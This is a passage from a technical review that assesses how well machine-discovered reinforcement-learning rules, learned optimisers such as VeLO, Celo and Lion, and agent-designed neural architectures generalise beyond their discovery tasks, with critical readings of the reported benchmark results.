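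Better evidence comes from three studies in which systems developed on more environments or tasks performed better. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. The same trend had appeared in LPG with toy environments. In *DiscoGen*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) also got better held-out results from research agents whose prompts had been developed on more tasks.

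LPO was learned on one robot and transferred to others, so varied training is not always necessary. It probably transferred because the search changed only one term of PPO, which already worked on all of these robots.

### Independent tests

Independent researchers have repeated DiscoRL's search only on a much smaller scale. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) asked whether randomly generated games could replace human-made ones. Each of the 16 discovery games consists of neural networks with random weights. One determines how the game's state changes after each action, another sets the score for the new state, and a third determines which action avoids a penalty. The search used 225 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57.

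The resulting rule beat an untrained meta-network on all 26 games in the study. On four generated games kept out of the search, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a well-known human-designed rule. On six human-made tasks, it lost to DQN every time and closed an average of 43% of the gap between the untrained meta-network and DQN. The learned rule therefore kept its lead over the untrained one on new kinds of task, but lost most of its strength. The study ran only one search, so it's unclear how much of this was luck. It's also unclear whether more training or more varied games would prevent the loss of strength.

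Gaspard also tested the released Disco103 on the human-made tasks. The table gives average scores over five agents, and higher is better:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
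| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 was ahead of DQN on two tasks and behind on four, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between runs. The Breakout score is the most surprising, because Disco103's agents barely beat those trained by a random rule even though Breakout was one of its discovery games. But the conditions were very different from those in the DiscoRL study. Agents read the game's 128 bytes of memory instead of images, had small networks and trained for only 4 million decisions. All the learned rules also used a single learning rate. These results don't contradict DiscoRL's scores, but they suggest that replacing DQN with Disco103 in a small project may well lower performance.

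### Robustness of the released rule

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103 under several disturbances, mostly in very small games. The rule has a memory that carries over between updates, so it can adapt to an agent's history. Its parameters stay fixed, so it does not improve itself.

One disturbance multiplied all the rewards by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but can upset training. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling object, Disco103 achieved at least 80% of the possible improvement over random play at every scale tested, from a thousandth of the normal reward to a thousand times it. When Luo reset Disco103's memory to zero after each update, the rule failed at the three smallest scales. A2C, a human-designed rule, scored almost nothing when rewards were a thousand times larger. A human-designed correction called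 PopArt fixed that, but not A2C's failure with very small rewards. In this game, at least, the machine-designed rule coped with changes in reward scale better than A2C did.

Disco103 also seemed to adapt faster than DQN when the effects of the actions in Catch were suddenly reversed, but only because it kept less old data. DQN was learning from a store of up to 100,000 past steps, much of which was misleading after the reversal. Disco103 led by 0.516 on a measure of performance over the whole period after the change. DQN led by 0.090 when Luo gave it a store the same size as Disco103's, and by 0.315 when Luo emptied its store at the moment of the change.

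Other results varied by task. In a version of Catch that never resets, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but in a tracking task DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 0.73. In a game that tests exploration, Disco103, A2C and DQN all handled mazes up to about the same depth. All 30 runs on the full Atari game Pong stayed near the lowest possible score. The first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to the test images. Luo did not establish why, so the setup rather than the rule could have caused the failure.

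### Comparing ways to find a rule

DiscoRL and LPO differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their results which kind of search is best. Goldie and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025. They took several parts of reinforcement learning that a machine could design and tried different ways of designing each one:

- They trained a neural network to do the job, usually by evolution.
- They trained a second network, of the same size or smaller, to copy the first. This is called distillation, and it can smooth out some of the original's overfitting.
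- They fitted a formula to the first network's outputs, which is called symbolic distillation.
- They had a language model, o3-mini, write new rules as code. It started from a human rule and saw the scores of its earlier attempts.

Most searches ran on either Ant or four small Atari-like games. The tests covered those games, four simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game.

| Part being designed | Familiar environments | New environments |
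|---|---|---|
| PPO's penalty (as in LPO) | Language model worst, the others similar | Language model best, small gains from some distillation |
| Simple optimiser | Language model best | Language model best |
| OPEN, without memory | Neural networks best, language model and formulas failed | Neural networks best, language model and formulas failed |
| OPEN, with memory | Original network strong, distillation poor | Language model better than the original network |
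| LPG | Not compared | Distilled networks better on average, with wide uncertainty |

For PPO's penalty, the language model's rules did worst on familiar environments but best on new ones. Goldie and colleagues explain this by saying that the rules stayed close to PPO, which people had already found to work widely. The rule written for Ant, for example, applies no penalty until an action's probability has changed by about 20%, much like PPO. The rule written for the Atari-like games differs more from PPO, because it never penalises changes to actions with a negative advantage. The explanation is therefore plausible, but the study did not test it separately.

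The optimiser results are harder to interpret. The language model's optimisers used a learning rate that people had tuned separately for each environment, including the new ones, while the neural networks had no such setting. In one version, the tuned rates ranged from 0.00025 for pole balancing to 1.17 for Space Invaders. The new environments were therefore not fully held out, and some of the language model's success is due to the tuning. Each search also ran only once because of the cost.

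The language model failed when the design had many unfamiliar inputs. OPEN uses about twenty, including a measure of how inactive each neuron is. In the version of OPEN without memory, the language model received explanations of the inputs but could not combine them into a working optimiser. In the version with memory, it did well by making only small changes to Adam.

Copying a network into another of the same size often slightly improved results on new environments and required no more experience. It failed for OPEN with memory, whose behaviour unfolds over thousands of steps. Copying into a smaller network was riskier than copying into one of the same size.

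Formulas fitted to the networks did not generalise better than the networks, although short designs were predicted to lose less performance on new tasks. In two cases the formulas produced numerical errors in new environments. One formula for OPEN moved every parameter by nearly the same amount plus some noise, whatever the direction of the gradient. DPO was also a short formula based on a network, but people had worked out which features mattered before writing it.

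### Freedom of search and generality

A search with more freedom can find rules that fit its discovery tasks better, but for PPO's penalty this led to worse performance on new tasks. Staying close to a human rule preserves some of that rule's generality but limits what the search can discover. It can also leave useful information unused, as with OPEN. Using a much wider range of discovery tasks seems to be the main way to get general rules from a free search. LPO-Zero used a few robot tasks and did worse than a search that started from PPO. DiscoRL used at least 57 complex games and found a rule that beat human-designed ones on ProcGen.

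Starting from good human code also leaves less room for improvement. Li, Ge and colleagues (*RLDiscover*, 2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of existing reinforcement-learning programs, with a separate search for each task. When they started from their own version of SAC, a human-designed rule often used for simulated robots, the median gain was 39.8% over 17 tasks. On nine of those tasks they also started from stronger open-source versions, and the median gain was 2.6%, compared with 20.1% when they started from their own version on the same nine. On four of the nine, the program evolved from their own version still scored below the unmodified open-source code.

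Li and colleagues report that some of their programs also transfer to unseen tasks. Of the 17 searches that began with their own SAC, 16 independently found a way to make learning less sensitive to extreme errors, which suggests that this change is broadly useful. The 2.6% gain is less certain and could be partly luck, because each search chose the best of five finalists using three training runs per finalist, and the winner's reported score comes from those same runs.

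## Judging learned optimisers

Almost every neural network needs an optimiser, so a learned one that worked everywhere would be very valuable, but it would have to cope with a huge range of tasks. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt so far and used 4,000 TPU-months of computation. Its optimiser, also called VeLO, beat well-tuned human designs on dozens of small tasks but became unreliable on large models and in long runs. Newer learned optimisers take only hours to train, and some of them scale further, partly because people again make some of the design decisions themselves. All of these optimisers were found by searches whose procedure was fixed.

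### From gradients to steps

For a parameter θ with gradient g at step t, Adam computes:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

- m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square.
- β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly these averages change.
- α is the learning rate, which people choose.
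- ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

(Adam also corrects the averages for starting at zero, which the formula leaves out.)

A learned optimiser usually keeps similar averages, often several that change at different speeds, but a small neural network turns them into a step. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, describe a common design in which the network has two outputs, here called d and s:

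$$\Delta\theta_t = -0.001\; d\; e^{\,0.001\,s}$$

d gives the direction and basic size of the step, and s stretches or shrinks it. The two factors of 0.001 keep steps small at the start of the search, when the network's outputs are still arbitrary. If d is 2 and s is 0, the parameter moves by −0.002, and s would have to reach 693 to double that. The same small network handles every parameter in turn, so it can train models of any size.

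VeLO adds a larger network with a memory, which takes in statistics about each layer, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, then sets the weights of the small network for that layer. This lets VeLO change its update rule from layer to layer and as training proceeds. Metz and colleagues saw step sizes within one model differ by up to six orders of magnitude, a spread that none of the hand-designed optimisers they examined produced. The user doesn't choose a learning rate, but has to enter the planned number of training steps at the start.

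### Why long runs are hard to learn from

Computing a meta-gradient, like the one in DiscoRL, requires tracing the effect of a small change to the optimiser through every step of a run. Over 1,000 steps, an effect that grows by 1% per step becomes about 21,000 times larger, while one that shrinks by 1% per step falls to 0.004% of its original size. Backpropagation through the whole run multiplies these per-step factors together, so the gradients tend to explode or vanish.

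Many researchers use evolution strategies instead. The outer loop makes a small random change to the optimiser's parameters, trains one model with that change and another with the opposite change, and compares the losses. Averaging many comparisons gives a steadier gradient, but each one takes two training runs.

Researchers can save computation by cutting a run into short segments and updating the optimiser after each one. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) notes that earlier studies had used only segments of the run. On its own, this truncation favours quick gains, as DiscoRL's short window does. A newer method, persistent evolution strategies, corrects for this by tracking the random changes made in earlier segments.

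Long runs are difficult even with this correction. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, note that small errors accumulate over a run, so it is most likely to diverge in its late steps. A search that always restarts from a fresh model keeps training the optimiser on the early steps, which it can already handle.

Metz and colleagues avoided truncation by training every model to the end. This took a lot of compute, but it meant the outer loop could optimise the final loss directly.

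### What VeLO could and could not do

The search for VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips. A program generated the discovery tasks by randomly combining model types, datasets, error functions and other settings. The tasks included training image classifiers, transformers and other learned optimisers. To save time, the search used quick tasks more often than slow ones.

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough for one chip to finish in under an hour. They measured speed by how many steps Adam would need to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. If Adam needed 20,000, VeLO's speedup was 2.

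VeLO was run once per task without tuning, while Adam was given the best of 15 learning rates. VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 tasks, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, it also beat the best of 1,000 settings for NAdamW, a variant of Adam. These are strong baselines, but the 83 tasks resembled the discovery tasks, and the comparison measured training loss rather than performance on new data.

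VeLO also did well on some types of task that were absent from the search, such as object detection and building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Its failures, which Metz and colleagues list themselves, fall into four groups:

- **Large models.** VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Its training of an 8-billion-parameter language model was unstable and went worse than with Adafactor, a human-designed optimiser that nobody had tuned, although VeLO had four times as many examples per step.
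- **Long runs.** The search mostly used runs of up to 20,000 steps, followed by a stage with runs of up to 200,000. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than the human baseline did in 184,000. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind the baseline and also did worse than in its own shorter runs.
- **Resumed training.** In a test on 620 tasks, simply continuing past the planned end was the worst of the options in 52% of cases. The loss also jumped when VeLO took over a model that another optimiser had partly trained, as people sometimes do in fine-tuning.
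- **Reinforcement learning.** VeLO had no discovery tasks of this kind. It trained the Ant robot to walk with PPO, but the robot earned much less reward than with Adam. With another training method, the robot only learned to stand still.

### The 2023 re-evaluation

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four larger tasks from MLCommons, a standard benchmark: predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet pictures and predicting the properties of molecules. They compared it with five human-designed optimisers, left at their default settings for every task. The team checked three claims.

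The first was that VeLO needs no tuning. Rezk and colleagues gave VeLO a planned number of steps that would fill either the whole time limit or 75% of it. With the shorter plan, VeLO reached the training target for adverts in 6,088 seconds but never reached the target for molecules. With the longer plan, it reached the molecule target in 13,215 seconds but not the advert target. The planned length is therefore a setting that affects whether VeLO reaches a target. However, the Adam variants also used learning-rate schedules based on a planned length, so VeLO was no harder to set up in this respect.

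The second claim was that VeLO reaches a lower loss. After equal numbers of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on molecules, and it clearly led in validation loss only on ImageNet. Its training loss on ImageNet, though, was 0.105, more than twice Adam's 0.047.

The third claim was that VeLO is faster. For each task, the team set a target based on the best optimiser's typical result after 75% of the budget, then counted the steps needed to reach it:

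| Target | Optimiser | Adverts | MRI | ImageNet | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adam | 3,497 | 21,262 | 102,029 | 47,419 |
| Training | VeLO | 5,252 | Not reached | Not reached | 71,649 |
| Validation | Adam | 5,025 | 13,344 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Validation | VeLO | 6,105 | 17,649 | 114,586 | 46,979 |

VeLO missed two training-loss targets and took about 50% more steps than Adam to reach the others, even though the search had rewarded low training loss. But it was the only optimiser to reach all four validation targets. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this is because some tasks encourage overfitting, so a weaker fit to the training data can help. VeLO's validation results are still useful to someone who doesn't want to tune anything, but tuning can do much better. On ImageNet, a tuned baseline reached 77.4% validation accuracy, compared with 72.9% for VeLO.

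The re-evaluation covers four tasks, with three runs each, and only two of the tasks overlap with the six MLCommons tasks in the original study. It is strong evidence against a general fourfold speedup, but not against every use of VeLO. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) compared several optimisers with untuned Adam on 12 small tasks. On average, VeLO did 4.5% better than Adam without tuning, and the best human design did 3.7% better when tuned for each task. Nine of the tasks are closely related, since they combine three similar networks with three datasets. The gain is modest given the 4,000 TPU-months used to train VeLO, but VeLO still looks like a reasonable choice for a small model that nobody has time to tune.

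### Celo and Celo2

In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) tried to get a general optimiser from far less computation. They used one GPU for 24 hours and four discovery tasks, in which a tiny network classifies pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels.

They made these tasks more varied by rescaling them. They divided the model's starting parameters by a random number τ between 0.001 and 1,000, then multiplied the parameters by τ whenever the model used them. This doesn't change the model's first outputs, but it changes the effect of a step of a given size, so the optimiser can't rely on one scale. The search first learned a rule for each parameter's step, then froze this rule and learned a schedule for the overall step size.

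Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo on 17 unfamiliar tasks, including small language models and vision transformers. They divided the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by Celo's final loss and averaged the middle half of the results, so a score above 1 beats Adam. Celo scored 1.20, or 1.07 without the rescaling. The score fell to 0.89 when the rule and the schedule were learned together, and the team reports that the optimiser quickly overfitted the discovery tasks. A smaller version of VeLO's design, trained on the same four rescaled tasks, scored 1.00. Celo's design did better in that comparison, but this doesn't show that Celo beats the original VeLO.

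Every test run lasted 2,000 steps, the same as the longest runs in the search. The results are therefore good evidence of generalisation to new types of small task, but provide no evidence about longer training.

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) later reported in *Celo2* that Celo fails on large tasks, and they blamed its learned schedule. Celo2 leaves the learning rate and schedule to people, as Adam does, and scales each update to a standard size. The search took 4.5 GPU-hours. The resulting optimiser stably trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times larger than the models in the search. It also worked for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, 25 times the longest run in the search, and beat AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, after the team tried seven learning rates for each optimiser.

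Celo2 also borrows from Muon, a recent human-designed optimiser that adjusts each layer's update as a whole to keep a few directions from dominating it. In a test on a 124-million-parameter language model, one version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in applying this adjustment to the output of its learned network instead of a running average of the gradient. Its final loss was 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. The learned network therefore made almost no difference to the final loss, although Celo2 was ahead for most of the run. The default version of Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.3679.

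In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, Celo2 did 6% worse than untuned Adam when run in the configuration its creators recommend. If that configuration used one learning rate for all 12 tasks, the result may mainly show how much Celo2 depends on tuning.

### Correcting for width and length

A learned optimiser can fail on a wider network for a simple reason. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs. If all the inputs are 1 and every weight rises by 0.001, a unit with 1,000 inputs changes its sum by 1, and a unit with 8,000 inputs changes it by 8. Thérien and colleagues therefore divide the learned step for each hidden layer by the number of inputs:

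$$\Delta\theta_t = -\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\; 0.001\; d\; e^{\,0.001\,s}$$

They also adjust the starting weights and the output layer. These corrections come from a theory that people had already used to adapt Adam to wide networks.

The team trained optimisers with and without the corrections on networks up to 1,024 units wide, in runs of 1,000 steps, then tested the optimisers on five types of task in much wider networks. At the largest widths, the uncorrected optimisers diverged or stopped improving. After 5,000 steps, the two corrected ones had average ranks of 1.6 and 2.0 among six optimisers, and Adam with the same kind of correction averaged 2.6. AdamW averaged 3.8, but the team had tuned it only at width 1,024, which puts it at a disadvantage in wider networks. The corrected optimisers were also stable for 25,000 steps, although the theory does not predict this.

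Huang and colleagues worked on run length directly. After each run, their search saves the model from the point of lowest loss, just before training stalled or diverged. About 80% of new runs resume from a saved point. Resuming this way made the search unstable when used alone, because the optimiser had to handle difficult late stages before it had learned the early ones. The search therefore starts by training the optimiser to imitate AdamW or Muon, then gradually lets it depart from them.

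This took less than seven GPU-hours. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer trained with a simple learned optimiser from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. A version of Celo2 trained this way reached 76.4%. It also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but did worse than Muon at 1.3 billion. The researchers had used the two smaller models to choose which optimiser to imitate and how often to resume, so only the largest was close to a held-out task. They acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong human designs, and suspect that four tiny discovery tasks are too few.

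Choi and colleagues tested their own optimiser, which decides how much weight to give gradients from different periods of the past, in even longer runs. The search used runs of only 160 steps, but the optimiser remained stable over 250,000 steps, with Adam handling the input and output layers. It clearly beat untuned Adam on one tiny language model (a loss of 3.40 against 3.74) and tied with it on another. It tied again on a model 25 times larger than the first, but both optimisers finished with a loss of 7.41, about twice the loss on the first model. Neither seems to have trained the larger model properly, so the tie is weak evidence that the optimiser scales.

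### Lion and the case for short formulas

Lion, like PowerSign, is a formula rather than a network. Google researchers presented it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), after a search that evolved short programs, starting from AdamW:

$$\Delta\theta_t = -\alpha\,\big(\text{sign}(0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big) \qquad m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

Lion moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradients only to choose the direction, apart from the λθ term, which pulls parameters towards zero. It stores one average per parameter, while Adam stores two. After the search, the researchers tested promising programs on larger tasks and simplified the winner.

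"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" reports that its optimiser, Lion, gave up to 2% higher accuracy for vision transformers on ImageNet and needed up to five times less computation for one large image-training task. On language models, Lion did about as well as Adam or better. Its advantage grew with the number of examples per step, and in some settings it was too small to be sure of.

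Later comparisons on language models found that Lion had little or no advantage over Adam and its variant AdamW. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* that Lion and Adam performed similarly, both at their best settings and across a wide range of others. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned Lion, AdamW and other optimisers for models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, and found that Lion performed close to AdamW.

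Lion therefore transfers more reliably than VeLO because it still works on large models, but its lead over human designs doesn't transfer as well. Lion may be reliable mainly because it started from a human design and people still choose its learning rate and schedule, rather than because it is simple. Celo2 uses a neural network but leaves the same choices to people, and it also works at 1.3 billion parameters. This suggests that learning the overall step size may be riskier than learning the direction of the step. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to develop formulas and networks on the same discovery tasks and give people the same choices in both cases.

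### Signs of failure in use

A short trial can miss divergence late in training. One of the uncorrected optimisers in Thérien and colleagues' study trained an image classifier for about 8,000 steps before training diverged. Signals inside the model can give an earlier warning. When VeLO trained a 100-million-parameter language model, the outputs of the model's units kept growing until they caused numerical errors. Metz and colleagues fixed this by pulling the parameters slightly towards zero, which added a setting to tune.

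VeLO's search rewarded only the final loss, so the loss can stall or even rise in the middle of a run and then drop sharply near the end. A plateau is therefore a less reliable sign that training has stopped improving. Comparisons between VeLO and Adam should use finished runs, not VeLO runs stopped early.

Training models of several sizes is the easiest way to see whether a learned optimiser loses its advantage with scale. VeLO matched a heavily tuned version of Adam on smaller vision transformers, began to fall behind at about 300 million parameters and was clearly worse at 650 million. The hand-designed optimiser needs retuning at each size, or the learned one may seem to scale better than it does. A hand-designed optimiser's lead can also shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues found that the best hand-designed alternatives to AdamW were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on their smallest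 models but only 1.1 times as fast on their largest.

The effect of task type is harder to predict. VeLO had its weakest MLCommons result on a graph network for molecules, yet it beat the human baseline on a similar network for crystals. On Atari games, VeLO's agents stopped improving at low scores, while Celo2 matched AdamW, although neither optimiser's search had included reinforcement learning. Task type is therefore a poor guide to how well a learned optimiser will perform, and users should compare it with a tuned Adam on the same task before they rely on it.

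## Judging discovered network architectures

Unlike an optimiser, which is used only during training, an architecture stays in the finished model and affects how it handles every later input. Older searches chose among building blocks that people had written, while newer ones let language-model agents write the layers themselves. The agents' best designs match or slightly beat comparable human ones on ordinary tests, but the margins are often small enough to be luck. Almost all the evidence on disturbed inputs comes from older kinds of search, and it shows that searching for accuracy can produce a fragile network. All the searches in this section follow a fixed procedure, except possibly one at a company called doubleAI.

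### From chosen blocks to written code

NAS-Bench-201 is a typical older search space for image classifiers. Each network repeats a small unit, or cell, with six connections. For each connection, the search picks one of five operations: a large convolution, a small convolution, averaging, passing the input on unchanged, or nothing. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but only 6,466 distinct networks.

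Language models can also search among fixed blocks. In *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, Loo and Braga-Neto (2026) gave language-model agents five types of block for approximating the solutions of equations, mostly from physics. When they replaced the agents with simple rules and kept the training budget the same, the results were about equally accurate on all five problems. The winning designs also transferred poorly. A network designed for one fluid-flow problem had an error of 0.713 on another, compared with 0.063 for the network designed for the second problem.

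Agents that write code can design networks that don't rely on a fixed set of building blocks, but their designs can also fail in more ways. A new layer may crash, run too slowly or give a language model access to the words it is supposed to predict.

### How ASI-ARCH searches

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present ASI-ARCH, a system that writes new layers for language models. A 2026 revision added further experiments. ASI-ARCH searches for alternatives to transformer attention that need less computation. Transformer attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size instead, so doubling the length only doubles the computation.

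The search starts from DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. DeltaNet updates its memory S like this:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

- k_t is a key, which determines where in the memory to store something.
- v_t is the value to store there.
- S_{t−1}k_t is what the memory currently returns for that key.
- β_t sets how far to correct it.

If the memory returns 3, the new value is 5 and β is 0.5, the memory will return 4 next time (for a key of length 1).

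Each round of the search has four steps:

1. An agent reads about earlier designs and their results, along with notes from about 100 human papers, and writes a new layer.
2. Automatic checks and a language model reject designs that contain mistakes or repeat old ideas.
3. The system trains a model with 20 million parameters and tests it.
4. Another agent analyses the results and writes notes for later rounds.

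The score for each design is:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big]$$

The first two terms measure improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark results. The function σ maps them to between 0 and 1, so increasing an already large gain adds little. J is a language model's rating of the design, including its novelty and elegance. As the measured gains level off, this rating has more influence on which designs are kept.

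The search included 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet and passed the first filters. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the human-designed baselines. They then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

Despite their freedom, the agents produced few radically new ideas. When a language model classified the origin of each design idea, it attributed 52% to human papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original thinking was only 6.6%. Most finalists combine familiar parts in several parallel paths and learn how much to use each one.

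### Do the finalists overfit?

Xu and colleagues tested the finalists on eight accuracy benchmarks from the search and six new ones. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Architecture | Search benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 |
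| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 |

On average, the finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the search benchmarks and by 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come from overfitting to the search benchmarks. But the lead shrank by more than 60% on the new benchmarks, which could equally be evidence of meta-overfitting.

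The results for Mamba2 cast doubt on both readings. People designed Mamba2, and this search did not select it, so it can't have overfitted in the same way. Yet it went from 0.71 points ahead of DeltaNet on the search benchmarks to 0.13 behind on the new ones, a drop of 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the finalists. The new benchmarks may suit DeltaNet, or they may barely distinguish between models of this size. With Mamba2 as the baseline, the finalists' average lead grows from 0.06 to 0.42.

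The differences on the new benchmarks are also tiny. One benchmark, QA4MRE, has 120 questions, so a single answer changes the six-benchmark average by 0.14 points, which is about the size of Mamba2's whole deficit. The finalists' gain depends on two benchmarks, BBQ and MetaBench. On the other four, they averaged about 0.1 points below DeltaNet. The new benchmarks are also fairly similar to the old ones. SWAG, for example, is an earlier version of HellaSwag, which the search used.

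Random variation in training adds more uncertainty, and the paper reports no repeated runs at 1.3 billion parameters. At 340 million, Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.94 points on seven benchmarks, but at 1.3 billion it lost by 0.88 on the same seven. This reversal could be a real effect of size or luck, but it is larger than the finalists' average lead. Xu and colleagues did rerun a smaller version of the search twice, and its best scores rose in a similar way each time. This suggests the search can reliably improve its own score, but not that its designs reliably win at a larger size.

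Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), gives somewhat better evidence of a real improvement. On Wikipedia articles, all five finalists scored between 15.77 and 16.65, compared with 16.66 for Mamba2 and 17.00 for DeltaNet. The score averages over many predictions, so random variation among test items matters less. But the search had also used this test, and each score still comes from one training run.

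The finalists therefore still work at 65 times the size of the models in the search, and they probably predict text a little better than DeltaNet after training on the same amount of data. We can't tell from the results whether there was overfitting, and we can't use them to rank the finalists reliably against Mamba2. The paper's headline claim is that the best finalist improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did. This compares the best of five designs with a single human one, and the average includes the search benchmarks. FusionGatedFIRNet, the best finalist on the search benchmarks, led DeltaNet by 1.52 points there but by only 0.25 on the new ones. We would expect its lead to shrink, because a design picked for having the highest score probably owes part of that score to chance.

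The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could train on 21% to 48% more text in the same time, which might remove the finalists' advantage.

### Transfer to other model families

Xu and colleagues also had the system summarise what its 105 best designs had in common and apply these rules to three other human designs. They report the results at 340 million parameters, on the eight search benchmarks:

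| Family | Original | Selected variant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 45.55 | 47.60 | 2.05 |
| Mamba2 | 47.84 | 48.19 | 0.35 |
| HGRN2 | 47.67 | 47.81 | 0.14 |

GLA's gain is the most convincing, because seven of its eight scores improved. Mamba2 improved on five of eight and HGRN2 on four, so their average gains could easily be luck. Of the three families, GLA is the most similar to DeltaNet, and it started well behind the other two. The rules brought it close to their level, perhaps by adding something that Mamba2 and HGRN2 already had. All these scores come from selected variants, tested on benchmarks that had guided the original search, so a fresh test might show smaller gains.

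### Letting a language model write the search space

Agents that write code can also define a space for an ordinary search to explore. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, built a system called AgentNAS that does this in three phases:

1. A language model designs and tests up to 160 networks for a task, and the system keeps the best.
2. The language model divides this network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot.
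3. An evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of these alternatives.

AgentNAS starts a new search for each task, so its results show how widely the search procedure works, not how widely any one architecture does. The 17 test tasks include recognising hand gestures from muscle signals and predicting fluid flow and the outcomes of chess games. For seven tasks, the team hid what the data was about. The language model could still examine the data, but it appears to have identified the subject only for chess. This makes it less likely that the model reproduced published solutions to those tasks.

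AgentNAS beat the published baselines on 11 of the 17 tasks, with one run per task. On six tasks, Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process with ten random seeds. Lower errors are better, and all except those for Darcy flow are percentages:

| Task | Best published baseline | AgentNAS, main run | AgentNAS, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical images | 48.23 | 38.71 | 45.21 |
| Tiled photographs | 7.72 | 8.48 | 9.09 |
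| Chess | 31.17 | 31.39 | 34.59 |
| Hand gestures | 6.37 | 8.04 | 8.21 |
| Darcy flow | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.0066 |
| Language | 2.08 | 0.49 | 2.10 |

The main run beat the ten-run average on all six tasks. Using that average, the lead on spherical images shrinks from 9.5 points to 3, and the clear win on Language becomes a tie. Two of the three wins remain, which is still a good result for a system that wasn't tuned for each task.

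The language model seems to help mainly by writing the search space. Random search did about as well as evolution in these spaces, and each did better on three of six tasks, so the choice of search method mattered little, as in earlier architecture searches. But on tiled photographs, random search reached an error of 11.3% after 160 trials in a space written by the language model, compared with 69.1% after 1,000 trials in an earlier space called einspace.

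Some of AgentNAS's success comes from how it trains its networks. With einspace's training settings, its error on spherical images rose from 38.71% to 58.83%. This was still lower than einspace's own 66.37%, so the architecture helped too.

The search could also make a network worse. On Language, the first network the model proposed had a test error of 0.32%. Further search reduced the error on the validation data, which was used for selection, from 9.98% to 5.98%, but raised the test error to 0.85%.

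### Changing a network while it trains

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that changes a network during training. The agent examines the network's internal state, looks for things it is failing to learn, and writes small programs to fix them. It then adds these programs to the network as new "code layers", and training continues. This is the company's own account of early experiments, and it provides weaker evidence than a study that outsiders have repeated.

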